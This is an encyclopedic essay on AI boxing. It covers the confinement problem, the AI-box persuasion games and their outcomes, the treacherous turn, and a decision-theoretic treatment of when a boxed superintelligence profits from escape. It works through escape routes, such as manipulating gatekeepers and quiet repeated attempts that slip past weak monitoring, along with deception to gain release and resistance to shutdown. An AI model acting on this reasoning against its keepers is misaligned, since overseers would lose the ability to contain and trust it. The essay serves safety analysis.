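# AI boxing and whether confinement limits what a superintelligence can achieve

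## What an AI box is and what the dispute is about

An AI box is a sealed computer system that lets an artificial intelligence (AI) exchange only limited information with a few people. The simplest version is one computer in a locked room, with no network connection and no machinery it can control. The AI can communicate only through a text terminal, where a person called the gatekeeper types questions and reads the replies. The gatekeeper has the power to let the AI out, for example by plugging in a network cable.

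Proponents see the box as a way to study or use an AI that might be dangerous. Critics reply that no box will hold an AI far smarter than the people confining it, or that such an AI could get most of what it wants without leaving. (An AI "wants" something here in the sense that it picks its outputs by how well it expects them to serve some goal.) The argument is mostly about superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

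Engineers routinely box ordinary AI systems in sandboxes, which are software enclosures where they can run and test a system apart from real networks. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for sandboxes meant to hold programs of any level of intelligence and to withstand leaks, cyberattacks from the inside and attempts to manipulate the staff. Engineers can test whether a sandbox holds a present-day system, but the result is at best indirect evidence about a superintelligence.

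### Barriers, channels and ways out

"Box", "confinement" and "containment" all mean any arrangement that restricts what an AI can receive from, send to or do in the world outside its computer. Some restrictions are physical. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, lists a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), a concrete bunker, and explosives that a willing gatekeeper could set off. It recommends "dumb" precautions over clever ones, because a superintelligence might hack an elaborate electronic lock but cannot break down a wall without limbs.

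Other restrictions limit information. The designers might allow only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", wipe the AI's memory after every run, or withhold facts about the outside world. The Oxford paper rates withholding facts as the least useful of these, since a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the questions alone.

The difference matters because improving the AI probably weakens one kind of restriction more than the other. A wall stays about as strong however intelligent the AI is, but a text terminal becomes less restrictive because a smarter AI can do more with the same hundred words.

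A channel is any path by which information passes between the box and the outside. Its capacity is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A terminal that permits three possible replies therefore carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits per reply. A covert channel is one that nobody built to carry information, such as the load that a program puts on a shared machine.

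An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A boxed AI is defined by what surrounds it rather than by what it does, so it need not be an oracle. It might spend its time in a simulated world and never answer a question. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that people often assume oracles are boxed and treat the study of oracles and the study of boxes as the same thing.

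There are also several ways for a box to fail:

- Release: a person with the authority to do so lets the AI out, however badly the AI has misled that person.
- Escape: the AI gets past the barriers without permission. A night janitor who smuggles in a phone at the AI's request is helping it escape, since the janitor has no right to free it.
- Outside influence: the AI has some effect on the world beyond the box, whether or not it ever leaves.

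### Where the idea came from

The engineering problem is older than the worry about superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, under which the program may not call any other program, would stop every leak. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. This holds for AI too, since the same system can be isolated in one laboratory and connected to the internet in another. An AI box has one advantage over Lampson's case. His leaking program has an accomplice outside who knows what to look for, while a boxed AI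 starts without one and has to recruit a person whose job is to refuse.

Twenty years later the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the problem to superhuman minds. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people safely examine and use the results of such machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". In his thought experiment, you are locked in your house with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge argued that over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set you free.

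On those numbers, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds for the masters, so a conversation that lasts two hours for them gives the prisoner more than two centuries to work. This is an enormous advantage, but only in thinking time between messages. The prisoner gets no extra messages or facts, because the masters still read and answer at their own pace. The argument also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, that the masters act on what they read, and that some piece of advice would free the prisoner without the masters being able to recognise that it would. The house example makes these assumptions easy to grant because the reader pictures a human prisoner, who already knows how humans think.

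Vinge thought superhuman intelligence involved more than speed. He called a merely faster mind "weakly superhuman" and doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. A strongly superhuman mind would presumably need less time than the prisoner in the house, but the thought experiment does not show how much less.

Vinge's prisoner gets out through advice that the masters follow for their own reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, focused on persuasion. His 2002 web page on the AI-box experiment opens with a dialogue in which one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other answers that a "transhuman" AI would simply make its keeper want to let it out, and that securing the box is beside the point because "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself,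 over private chat for at least two hours, against people who were certain they would refuse to release it. He described the results as anecdotal evidence. Under his rules, the AI's player does not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, even though a real AI could obviously use one to escape. Only a voluntary decision to let the AI go counts, so the game doesn't test how much an AI could influence the outside world while still confined.

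Academic work followed about a decade later. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers raised the question of a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would first create advanced AI inside a virtual world that lets nothing out. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to formalise that problem and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from superintelligence while people drew some benefit from it. He did not claim that this was a permanent solution. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he considered long-term secure confinement unlikely but still hoped that a protocol would help. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, narrowed the question to oracles and found considerable difficulties even with those.

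Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then gave the field much of its vocabulary. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, describes two ways of constraining an oracle. Capability control, which includes boxing, limits what an AI can do, while motivation selection shapes what it wants. The guide also notes that an oracle might still be useful to its owners even if its goals differ from theirs, which is in tension with the idea that everything depends on the AI's goals.

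### Four claims that people run together

"You can't box a superintelligence" can mean at least four things, and the arguments for them have little in common.

- The AI will get out.
- The AI need not get out to have its way.
- A box that truly holds is useless.
- Nobody will use a strict box.

An AI could escape by getting through its box's barriers, or a person could release it, and predicting each requires different evidence. Engineers can check for escape routes by inspecting walls and cables. The Oxford paper on oracles holds that a well-designed physical box would prevent escape by any route except social engineering, which means deceiving or manipulating people into doing things. If that is right, confinement depends mainly on the gatekeeper, the person who can let the AI out. To show that the gatekeeper would fail, the paper relies largely on cases in which people playing the AI talked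 their way out. It also argues that most people can think of three or four plausible ways to talk or trick themselves out, so a superintelligence would think of better ones. This is a reason to worry, but a method that sounds plausible in theory may well fail on a real guard who expects it.

An AI can influence the outside world without any such failure. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, warn that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world through the content of their answers, which the gatekeeper is supposed to pass on. An oracle might supply brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or it might become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. That dependence could develop without deception, even if every answer were true.

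Some argue that a secure box is useless because people must at least observe an AI to benefit from it, and observation lets information out. A box with no leaks would therefore give its owners nothing. This is close to true by definition, but it doesn't settle whether the boxes people actually propose are useful, because those let some answers through. The open question is whether a channel can be wide enough for the owners' purposes but too narrow for the AI's. Arbital gives the example of a fairly narrow channel, a machine that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but "can't see how to use" this capability to save the world. That is a demanding standard of usefulness, since the machine would still be valuable to mathematicians.

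Whether anyone would use a strict box depends on firms and governments, not only on the AI's intelligence. The standard argument that no one would comes from Vinge, who was writing about rules built into the machine's mind rather than confinement. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. This reasoning applies fairly well to boxes, since a box also puts its owner at a disadvantage that competitors can avoid. It is weaker for a box that a laboratory uses only for a few months of testing before release.

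An engineer who runs a drug-designing AI in a bunker might be confident that it will never leave, because there is no network and no one on the staff has the means to copy it. But if her company manufactures whatever compounds the AI proposes, often without understanding why they work, a compound that serves some goal of the AI's could reach millions of patients. In that case she would accept that the AI could achieve its goals without escaping. If she restricted it to yes-or-no answers about chemistry, she might find that the box now holds and that the answers are still worth having, yet expect the company to scrap the arrangement within a year because a rival sells an AI that can hold a conversation. She would then reject every claim in the list except the one about use.

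Two of the claims can be combined to argue that no box is both safe and worth building. The argument also requires that any channel wide enough to be useful is wide enough for the AI to escape or get its way. Neither claim establishes this, and it could be true for one use of the AI and false for another.

### What the AI could achieve, what it will do, and who gets hurt

The claim that the AI need not get out has a strong version, on which a confined superintelligence could still achieve almost everything that a free one could. To make sense of "almost everything" one needs a measure. A policy is a complete plan that says what the AI does in every situation it may meet. Let $U$ be a number that scores outcomes by the AI's own goals. The achievable utility from a situation $s$ is the highest expected score of any policy open to the AI from there:

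$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid s, \pi\,\right]$$

The AI loses the difference between $V(\text{free})$ and $V(\text{boxed})$ by being boxed. Expressing this loss as a share requires choosing a zero point, because utility scales have no natural zero. A reasonable choice is the outcome in which people switch the AI off at once. If that outcome scores 0, freedom scores 100 and the box scores 97, the boxed AI keeps 97 per cent of what it could have had.

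An agent's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of a reward for each period it must wait. With a factor of 0.99 per year, a reward ten years away keeps about 90 per cent of its value, while with a factor of 0.5 it keeps about a thousandth. An agent with a factor near 1 is patient, so it loses little by waiting in a box for a while if something good follows.

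Achievable utility is the highest expected utility of any policy, including policies the AI never discovers, so it does not predict what the AI will do. The expectation uses the real probabilities in the world, not the AI's estimates of them. If some 400-word message would make this particular gatekeeper open the door, then typing it counts towards $V(\text{boxed})$ from the start, even if the AI cannot tell that message from the countless others that would fail. Similarly, a chess position can be a forced win in forty moves even though neither player sees the win and they agree to a draw.

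It also does not measure harm to people, because $U$ scores outcomes only by the AI's goals. An AI that cares only about answering today's question correctly may reach its maximum utility inside the box without hurting anyone. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with copies of itself might lose 99.9 per cent of its achievable utility to a good box and still kill a great many people by giving one piece of bad advice that somebody follows.

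## The claim that a box costs a superintelligence little

In terms of achievable utility, the claim is that the best policy open to a boxed superintelligence is worth nearly as much to it as the best policy open to a free one. For some small number $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\text{boxed}) \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\, V(\text{free})$$

where the zero point is again the outcome in which people switch the AI off at once.

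The claim can be true even if time in the box is worthless to the AI. An AI that is certain to be out within a week and has centuries of work planned for afterwards loses almost nothing to the box, even if it achieves nothing that week. Nearly all the value lies in what the AI does after it leaves, or in what people outside do on its behalf.

The argument here is a reconstruction. Part of it comes from Vinge's example of a prisoner who talks his way out of the house. The rest comes mainly from two ideas in the literature on AI risk, one about what an AI does when people block its preferred plan and one about why it might behave well until it is free.

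### Blocked plans and patient ones

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that if programmers penalise the course of action that best serves an AI's goal, along with everything they think resembles it, the AI may settle on the most similar course that the penalty doesn't cover. In its example, an AI that aims at human happiness starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, the AI turns to cocaine, and when they penalise every drug they can name, it looks into inventing a new one. After further patches, it considers building a separate machine to administer the heroin, paying humans to do it, and running an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. Each patch works until the AI gets a little smarter and thinks of more options.

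If a box only blocks some plans and leaves close substitutes open, the AI loses only the difference in how well its best plan and the nearest substitute work, which may be small. An AI with no network connection might ask a technician to carry its files out on a memory stick. If its keepers start searching the technicians, it might write software that the company would want to install on its own servers.

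This argument extends the original idea, which is about penalties written into an AI's goal rather than walls around it. The idea also requires a rich domain, meaning one where nobody can list every plan similar to the forbidden one. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square does the job of the centre. A terminal that permits only three replies is closer to tic-tac-toe than to pharmacology, at least in the options open to the AI. Arbital recommends that AIs work from a list of approved strategies rather than from everything not on a forbidden list, and a strict box is roughly a list of approved strategies. The argument is therefore strongest against loose boxes with an open-ended text channel. It also doesn't estimate how much worse the best remaining plan is than the forbidden one, and that plan may take many years longer.

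A commenter on the entry, Paul, found the worry basically sensible but took it as a reason to avoid certain designs altogether. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise some quantity and then rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed". The reply was that the disagreement might be about whether advanced AIs will choose actions by their consequences at all, or maximise anything over a rich space of options. The same question applies to the claim about boxes, because $V(\text{boxed})$ and $V(\text{free})$ may not describe anything about an AI that has no stable goal it pursues across situations.

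*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes a scenario in which researchers release an AI from confinement because it behaved well in tests. Driverless trucks and military drones have fewer accidents as engineers make them smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, where it cooperates, and does so more as its intelligence grows. The researchers let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and, once it is strong enough, begins without warning to reshape the world according to its own values.

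Good behaviour could get the AI released without any feat of persuasion. Its keepers already want to release it, since they built it to use it, and they treat its good behaviour as the evidence they need. Bostrom adds that the AI might not even try to survive. If it expects its builders to give a similar goal to a successor, it could advance that goal by malfunctioning in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure trust the next system more.

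### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The AI's goals concern mostly the outside world and the long run.
2. Some permitted course of outputs leads with high probability to release, to escape, or to as much influence as a free AI would have.
3. Delay costs the AI little.
4. The AI can find that course of outputs.

The premise about goals depends heavily on those goals being long-term. An AI that only wants a particular horse to win this afternoon can do nothing about it if the box holds until evening. An AI that wants nothing outside the box loses nothing by being confined, and some designers hope to build one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is right, a superintelligence could have vast, long-term ambitions, but it could just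 as well have modest ones, so the thesis shows that the premise is possible without showing that it is likely.

Writers on AI risk often assert that a boxed superintelligence would have a way around its confinement. *AI Boxing*, a short entry on the discussion site LessWrong, says long-term boxing is unlikely to work because a superintelligence "could persuade someone" to free it, most likely the human who talks to it. "Could" covers everything from a chance of one in a thousand to near certainty, and the claim that a box barely limits a superintelligence requires a high chance. How persuasive such an AI would be is partly an empirical question, and people have run role-played games and trials to study it. Yudkowsky's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* gives a more general reason, that there is "no such thing as hands that can be wielded only for good purposes", where the hands are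 the people who act on an AI's outputs. That seems right, but hands that can do some harm may still be too weak to achieve what a free AI could.

Another reason is that people may not foresee what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our own minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play, but it is easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the board. If a boxed superintelligence resembles the program on the board, our failure to think of a way around the box is weak evidence that none exists. That failure is no evidence that a way does exist, though, and the box's designers are trying to keep the AI as limited as the chess program is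 in the wider world.

The inequality at the head of this section does not depend on the premise that the AI can find the route, because achievable utility counts policies that the AI never discovers. If the way out is a six-digit code that the AI knows nothing about and may guess only once, the box barely reduces the AI's achievable utility, even though the AI will almost certainly guess wrong and stay confined. Using the claim as a warning therefore requires all four premises.

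### An estimate

The premises fit into a simple estimate. Choose some plan that the box permits. Let $q$ be the chance that it succeeds, where success means that the AI reaches a position as good as a free AI's apart from the time it has lost. Let $d$ be the share of $V(\text{free})$ that it loses through the delay, and count failure as worth zero. The plan then yields $(1-d)\,V(\text{free})$ with chance $q$ and nothing otherwise. Since $V(\text{boxed})$ is the value of the best available plan, it is at least as large as the value of this one:

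$$V(\text{boxed}) \ge q\,(1-d)\,V(\text{free})$$

The result depends heavily on the numbers. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a ten-year wait multiplies the value of everything afterwards by $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The fraction lost, $d$, is then about 0.65, so even if success is certain, only about a third of the value remains.

| Chance of success | Delay | Share of free value kept |
|---|---|---|
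| 0.9 | negligible cost | about 90% |
| 0.9 | ten years at a yearly factor of 0.99 | about 81% |
| 1 | ten years at a yearly factor of 0.9 | about 35% |
| 0.01 | negligible cost | about 1% |

The plan most likely to succeed is not always the best one for an AI that values success less the later it comes. Suppose one plan takes three years and works half the time, while another takes thirty years and works nine times in ten. If each year of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99, the slow plan is worth about 67 per cent as much as immediate, certain success, and the fast plan 49 per cent. If the yearly factor is 0.9, the slow plan is worth under 4 per cent and the fast plan 36 per cent. A patient AI can therefore benefit from slow, reliable plans that an impatient one would reject.

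Counting failure as zero is a simplification. A failed plan might leave the AI free to try something else, in which case the estimate is too low. Failure might also be worse for the AI than an immediate switch-off, because its keepers might learn enough from the attempt to build a system with opposite goals. In that case the estimate is too high.

The estimate is also only a lower bound. One good plan is enough to show that a box limits a superintelligence only slightly. Defenders who think the box limits it a lot have to bound $q(1-d)$ from above for every plan the box permits, including plans nobody has thought of. That is much harder unless the box is so narrow that the plans can do very little.

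### What waiting costs

An AI with goals that span the whole reachable universe would lose very little of it to cosmic expansion by waiting. That expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies continually pass out of reach of anything leaving Earth, even at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how quickly this happens. He was writing about spacefaring civilisations, but the same calculation applies to an AI. The affectable universe, which is the region that something starting here and now could still influence, has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of delay shrinks its volume by about one part in 5 billion.

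In absolute terms that is about three galaxies a year. As a share it takes a very long time to matter:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

About 20 billion galaxies are within reach today, but after roughly 150 billion years only the 55 in our Local Group would be. These proportions are much the same for any travel speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. They assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that this is not settled.

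By this measure, ten years in a box would mean a loss of $d \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$. Ord points out that a year of delay is worth it for a civilisation if it improves the chance of success by just one part in 5 billion. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom similarly argues that utilitarians should care more about whether colonisation ever happens than about how soon, even though each year of delay wastes an enormous amount of value. By the same reasoning, an AI should wait quietly in the box for as long as doing so even slightly improves its chance of achieving its goals.

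But other risks of delay probably matter more to a boxed AI than receding galaxies. While it waits, a rival project may release another AI that takes the resources first. If the rival takes half of them for good, $d$ is at least 0.5, however slowly the galaxies recede. The company may also run out of money, or replace the model with a newer one that has different goals. Each of these lowers $q$, and few boxed AIs could count on being safe from them. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that such an event ends the AI's prospects, a ten-year plan has at most about a 60 per cent chance of success, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$. Even a perfectly patient AI would then have a reason to hurry.

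### What follows if the AI can always try again

In one mathematical setting, a box does not limit what a superintelligence can achieve. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a simple model of choice over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the agent reached that state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives for every step it spends there.

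Suppose there are finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other, even if each attempt has only a small chance of success. Then the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting point. Let $g$ be the highest average available from any state, and let $s^*$ be a state that offers it. An agent that starts elsewhere can head for $s^*$. Because there are finitely many states, there is a number of steps $n$ within which the agent reaches $s^*$ with probability at least some fixed $p > 0$, wherever it starts. If it fails, it tries again from where it ended up, so it needs at most $1/p$ rounds of $n$ steps on average. Once it arrives, it can earn an average of $g$ per step. The reward it missed on the way is finite, so it doesn't change the average over an endless future.

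In a model where the box is one state and freedom is another, an exit that works one time in a million is worth as much to a patient agent as one that always works, because the agent can try as often as it needs and has forever to enjoy the result. Delay matters to an agent that discounts future rewards. If leaving takes ten steps and certainly works, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step may lose up to about 10 per cent, which is the estimate above with $q = 1$.

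Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a related bound. They measure how well placed an agent is by averaging over many possible goals. For a state $s$ and discount factor $\gamma$, they define

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R$ is the best discounted total the agent can get under reward function $R$, and the expectation runs over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for merely being in $s$ at the start, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$, where all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is at most 0.01.

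The result about averages does not hold if the agent can be permanently shut down. In an MDP, permanent shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave because every action leads back to it. A failure that leads to shutdown therefore ends all further attempts.

The size of the damage depends on a ratio. Let each attempt free the AI with chance $p$, lead its keepers to shut it down for good with chance $h$, and otherwise change nothing. The chance that the AI ever gets free is then

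$$q = \frac{p}{p+h}$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand and $h$ is one in a hundred, $q$ is about 9 per cent, so even a perfectly patient AI loses most of what it could have had. Making escape rare is not enough, because with $p$ at one in a million and $h$ at one in a hundred million, the AI eventually gets out 99 per cent of the time. A patient AI would prefer many quiet attempts, each unlikely to succeed, to one bold attempt that its keepers would notice. Keepers can limit the number of attempts by adding a risk that does not depend on what the AI does, such as deleting it after a month's work whether or not it has misbehaved, provided that it cannot pass anything on to the next copy.

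### What the power-seeking theorems add

The main theorems in that paper concern what most goals have in common. Suppose each reward is a random draw between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a terminal state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, while an agent that can choose between two places and stay in either has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Turner and colleagues also show that when one branch of a decision contains a copy of everything in the other branch plus something more, the wider branch is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the narrower one. This is because swapping rewards between the branches turns any reward function for which the narrower branch is better into one for which the wider branch is better. As a result, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In *Pac-Man*,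 for example, it is optimal under most reward functions not to walk into a ghost straight away, even though almost none of those functions resembles the game's own scoring.

This helps to explain why AIs with many different goals might resist being switched off, but it gives much less support to the claim about boxes. Turner and colleagues write that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", and a box is an attempt to make it physically impossible. One of their results on seeking POWER also requires that the agent be unable to return to the decision after taking the narrower branch, so it does not cover an AI that can decline to escape today and face the same choice tomorrow. The theorems assume finite MDPs, agents that choose perfectly and a state that the agent can see in full, whereas a boxed AI cannot see what its gatekeeper is thinking.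 *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement of perfect choice and covers a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend on the expected utility of outcomes. It still takes as given which outcomes the agent can reach, which is the point in dispute when people argue about boxing.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises the step from "power would help" to "the AI will seize power". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as resources or survival would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower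 humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The claim that a box costs a superintelligence little is closest to Goal Realization, so most of it survives this criticism. The criticism does change the numbers if the AI cares how it gets out. Suppose freedom is worth 100 to an AI, and a deceptive plan has $q = 0.9$ and a negligible delay, so the plan is worth 90. If the AI's goals also count deceiving its keepers as a loss of 95, the plan is worth −5, which is worse for the AI than being switched off.

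Thorstad considers the argument that misaligned AIs would lack such scruples. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees, since an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned. The argument needs AIs that badly underweight human disempowerment, or that value some other goal so much that it outweighs everything else. A goal that can always be advanced by acquiring another galaxy might well do so, which is why the premise about goals matters so much. To show that capable systems understand more than a literal goal, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models grasp what people mean by an instruction, but it is poor evidence about a superintelligence's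 motives. An AI planning a treacherous turn would give the same reply, and Thorstad accepts that such a system would not announce its plans.

His objections to the theorems are more damaging. Thorstad (2024) notes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that they count reward functions without asking which ones designers would choose. He cites a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow: if one assumes little about the designers, Goal Pursuit holds only for keeping options open, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Thorstad also objects to treating the AI as clever enough to overpower humanity while modelling it as a simple reward-maximiser that cannot weigh the reasons against doing so. Both points count against using the theorems to predict a takeover. Gallow's result is still a concern for boxing, though, because an AI that only wanted to keep its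 options open would have some reason to prefer not being confined.

### Why a costly box can still leave a motive

Suppose an AI's best plan for escaping its box has a 1 per cent chance of success, its keepers will never release it, and life in the box is worth nothing to it. The box has destroyed 99 per cent of the AI's achievable utility, but the AI still does better by trying to escape, because even a small chance of success is worth more to it than staying. The threat of shutdown does not deter it, since shutdown is also worth nothing to it.

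The keepers can change its calculation by holding out the prospect of release. Let $r$ be the chance that good behaviour eventually earns it, and let $d_q$ and $d_r$ be the shares of value lost to delay on the two paths. If a failed attempt ends all hope of release, the AI does better by attempting to escape only when

$$q\,(1-d_q) > r\,(1-d_r)$$

If an immediate escape attempt has a probability of success of $q = 0.01$ and the AI has a 30 per cent chance of being released after ten years, an AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 should wait, because waiting is worth about 10 per cent of immediate freedom to it. At a factor of 0.7, waiting is worth only about 0.8 per cent, less than the 1 per cent from an immediate attempt, so the AI should try to escape today. The patient AI behaves impeccably for ten years even though its goals are no better than the impatient one's. Bostrom's sandbox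 story has this difficulty, because the researchers in it read a long record of cooperation as a sign of good values.

A failed escape attempt that nobody notices need not end the AI's hope of release. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the keepers catch the AI and shut it down with probability $c$, and any other failure leaves its record clean. Let $r$ be the value of behaving well throughout, as a share of the value of freedom. Ignoring delay, attempting once and then behaving well is worth $q + (1 - q - c)\,r$. With $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.3$, the attempt is worthwhile only if $c$ is below about 2.3 per cent. Good monitoring can therefore deter an attempt that the difficulty of escape alone would not, provided that the AI has something to lose.

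Keepers who never intend to release the AI could give it a reason to stay by making the box valuable to it. If staying is worth $b$ to the AI and a failed escape attempt forfeits it, an immediate attempt with probability $q$ of success is worthwhile only when $q\,V(\text{free}) > b$. If $V(\text{free})$ is 100 and $q$ is 1 per cent, any $b$ above 1 is enough to keep it in. But an AI that values freedom a million times more than anything its keepers can provide will try to escape whenever its chance of success is better than one in a million.

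## The AI-box experiments and later trials of persuasion

Whether an AI could talk its way out of a box depends on how well it argues and how stubbornly its gatekeeper refuses. Nobody can measure this for a superintelligence, so estimates of its chance of success $q$ have to rely on substitutes. One is the role-played game that Yudkowsky began in 2002. The other is a set of trials in which researchers measured how far language models change people's minds in text conversations.

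### How the game works

The person playing the AI and the gatekeeper chat privately by text for a length of time they agree on beforehand, normally at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not let the AI out by the end, the person playing the AI pays a small sum.

Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after his first two games. Before those, the players had agreed on just secrecy and the two-hour minimum.

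Some rules make the game harder for the person playing the AI than a real box would be for a real AI. That player may not bribe or threaten the other person outside the story, although the AI may promise the gatekeeper anything within it. The release must be voluntary, so a gatekeeper who types "You are out" in answer to another question has not lost. The gatekeeper may resist logically or illogically, drop out of character, or just say no for two hours, and has the final say in any dispute about the rules.

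Other rules favour the AI's player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up and cannot arrange to destroy the hardware as soon as the AI asks to be freed. A single gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI, and may not consult friends or make the AI argue with an imaginary committee. The AI's player also decides the result of every test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can type "here's a cure", and the cure counts as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the player can announce that the week has passed. A real gatekeeper could spend that week testing the cure and consulting colleagues, but the one in the game gains nothing from it. The gatekeeper is still free to disregard all of this.

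In the AI-box experiments, both players keep everything except the outcome secret unless they both agree to publish. Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who read a winning argument would say it would never have worked on them, and would feel safe. But the AI player might have used a different argument on a different gatekeeper.

### The games on record

Yudkowsky won both of his games in 2002. People then began offering him thousands of dollars to play against them, and he played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped playing because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

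The other prolific player, Tuxedage on LessWrong, lost as the AI in January 2013, then reported one win in each role that September in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* Under his modified rules, the gatekeeper could no longer type "k" after every message without reading it, or look at other websites during the game. Both changes help the AI's player. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, written about a decade later, Datawitch described losing to a housemate called Ra after about four hours.

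| AI's player | Gatekeeper | Date | Money at stake | Did the AI get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Three people | Later | Thousands of dollars | Once, followed by two losses |
| Probably Justin Corwin | Several people | Unclear | Unclear | All but one time, by a reader's recollection |
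| Tuxedage | One person | January 2013 | Not stated | No |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | September 2013 | Not stated | No |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | September 2013 | $20 to play, $40 for a win | Yes |
| Tuxedage | Two people | September 2013 | Not stated | No, both times |
| Tuxedage | Two people | By December 2013 | Not stated | Yes, both times |
| An online role-player | A role-playing partner | 2015 | None mentioned | Yes |
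| A first-time player | An anonymous gatekeeper | Undated | None mentioned | No |
| Ra | Datawitch | About 2024 | None | Yes |

At the end of 2013, Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses, which matches the table if he excluded the game he won as gatekeeper. Playing as the AI, he and Yudkowsky won 6 of 11 games between them.

The series that is probably Corwin's would be the most impressive result if the account of it were reliable, but it comes from a reader of Tuxedage's post who was recalling it from what they called an "extremely fallible memory". The gatekeepers seem to have had no connection to LessWrong. All of them opened the box except one, a fundamentalist Christian who refused to discuss the matter past a certain point because she thought artificial intelligence was immoral. This is weak evidence that the wins did not all come from one small online community.

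The 2015 game is the most informative, because the players published most of the log. The gatekeeper had put his chance of losing at zero. He spent most of the session asking questions to run down the clock, which worked rather well. The AI's player had prepared one main argument, that confining a thinking being was cruel, and returned to it whenever there was an opening. Late in the game, the AI character became frightened that its keepers had already wiped and restored it many times, and begged to be told that it was the first copy. The gatekeeper ran out of replies and released it.

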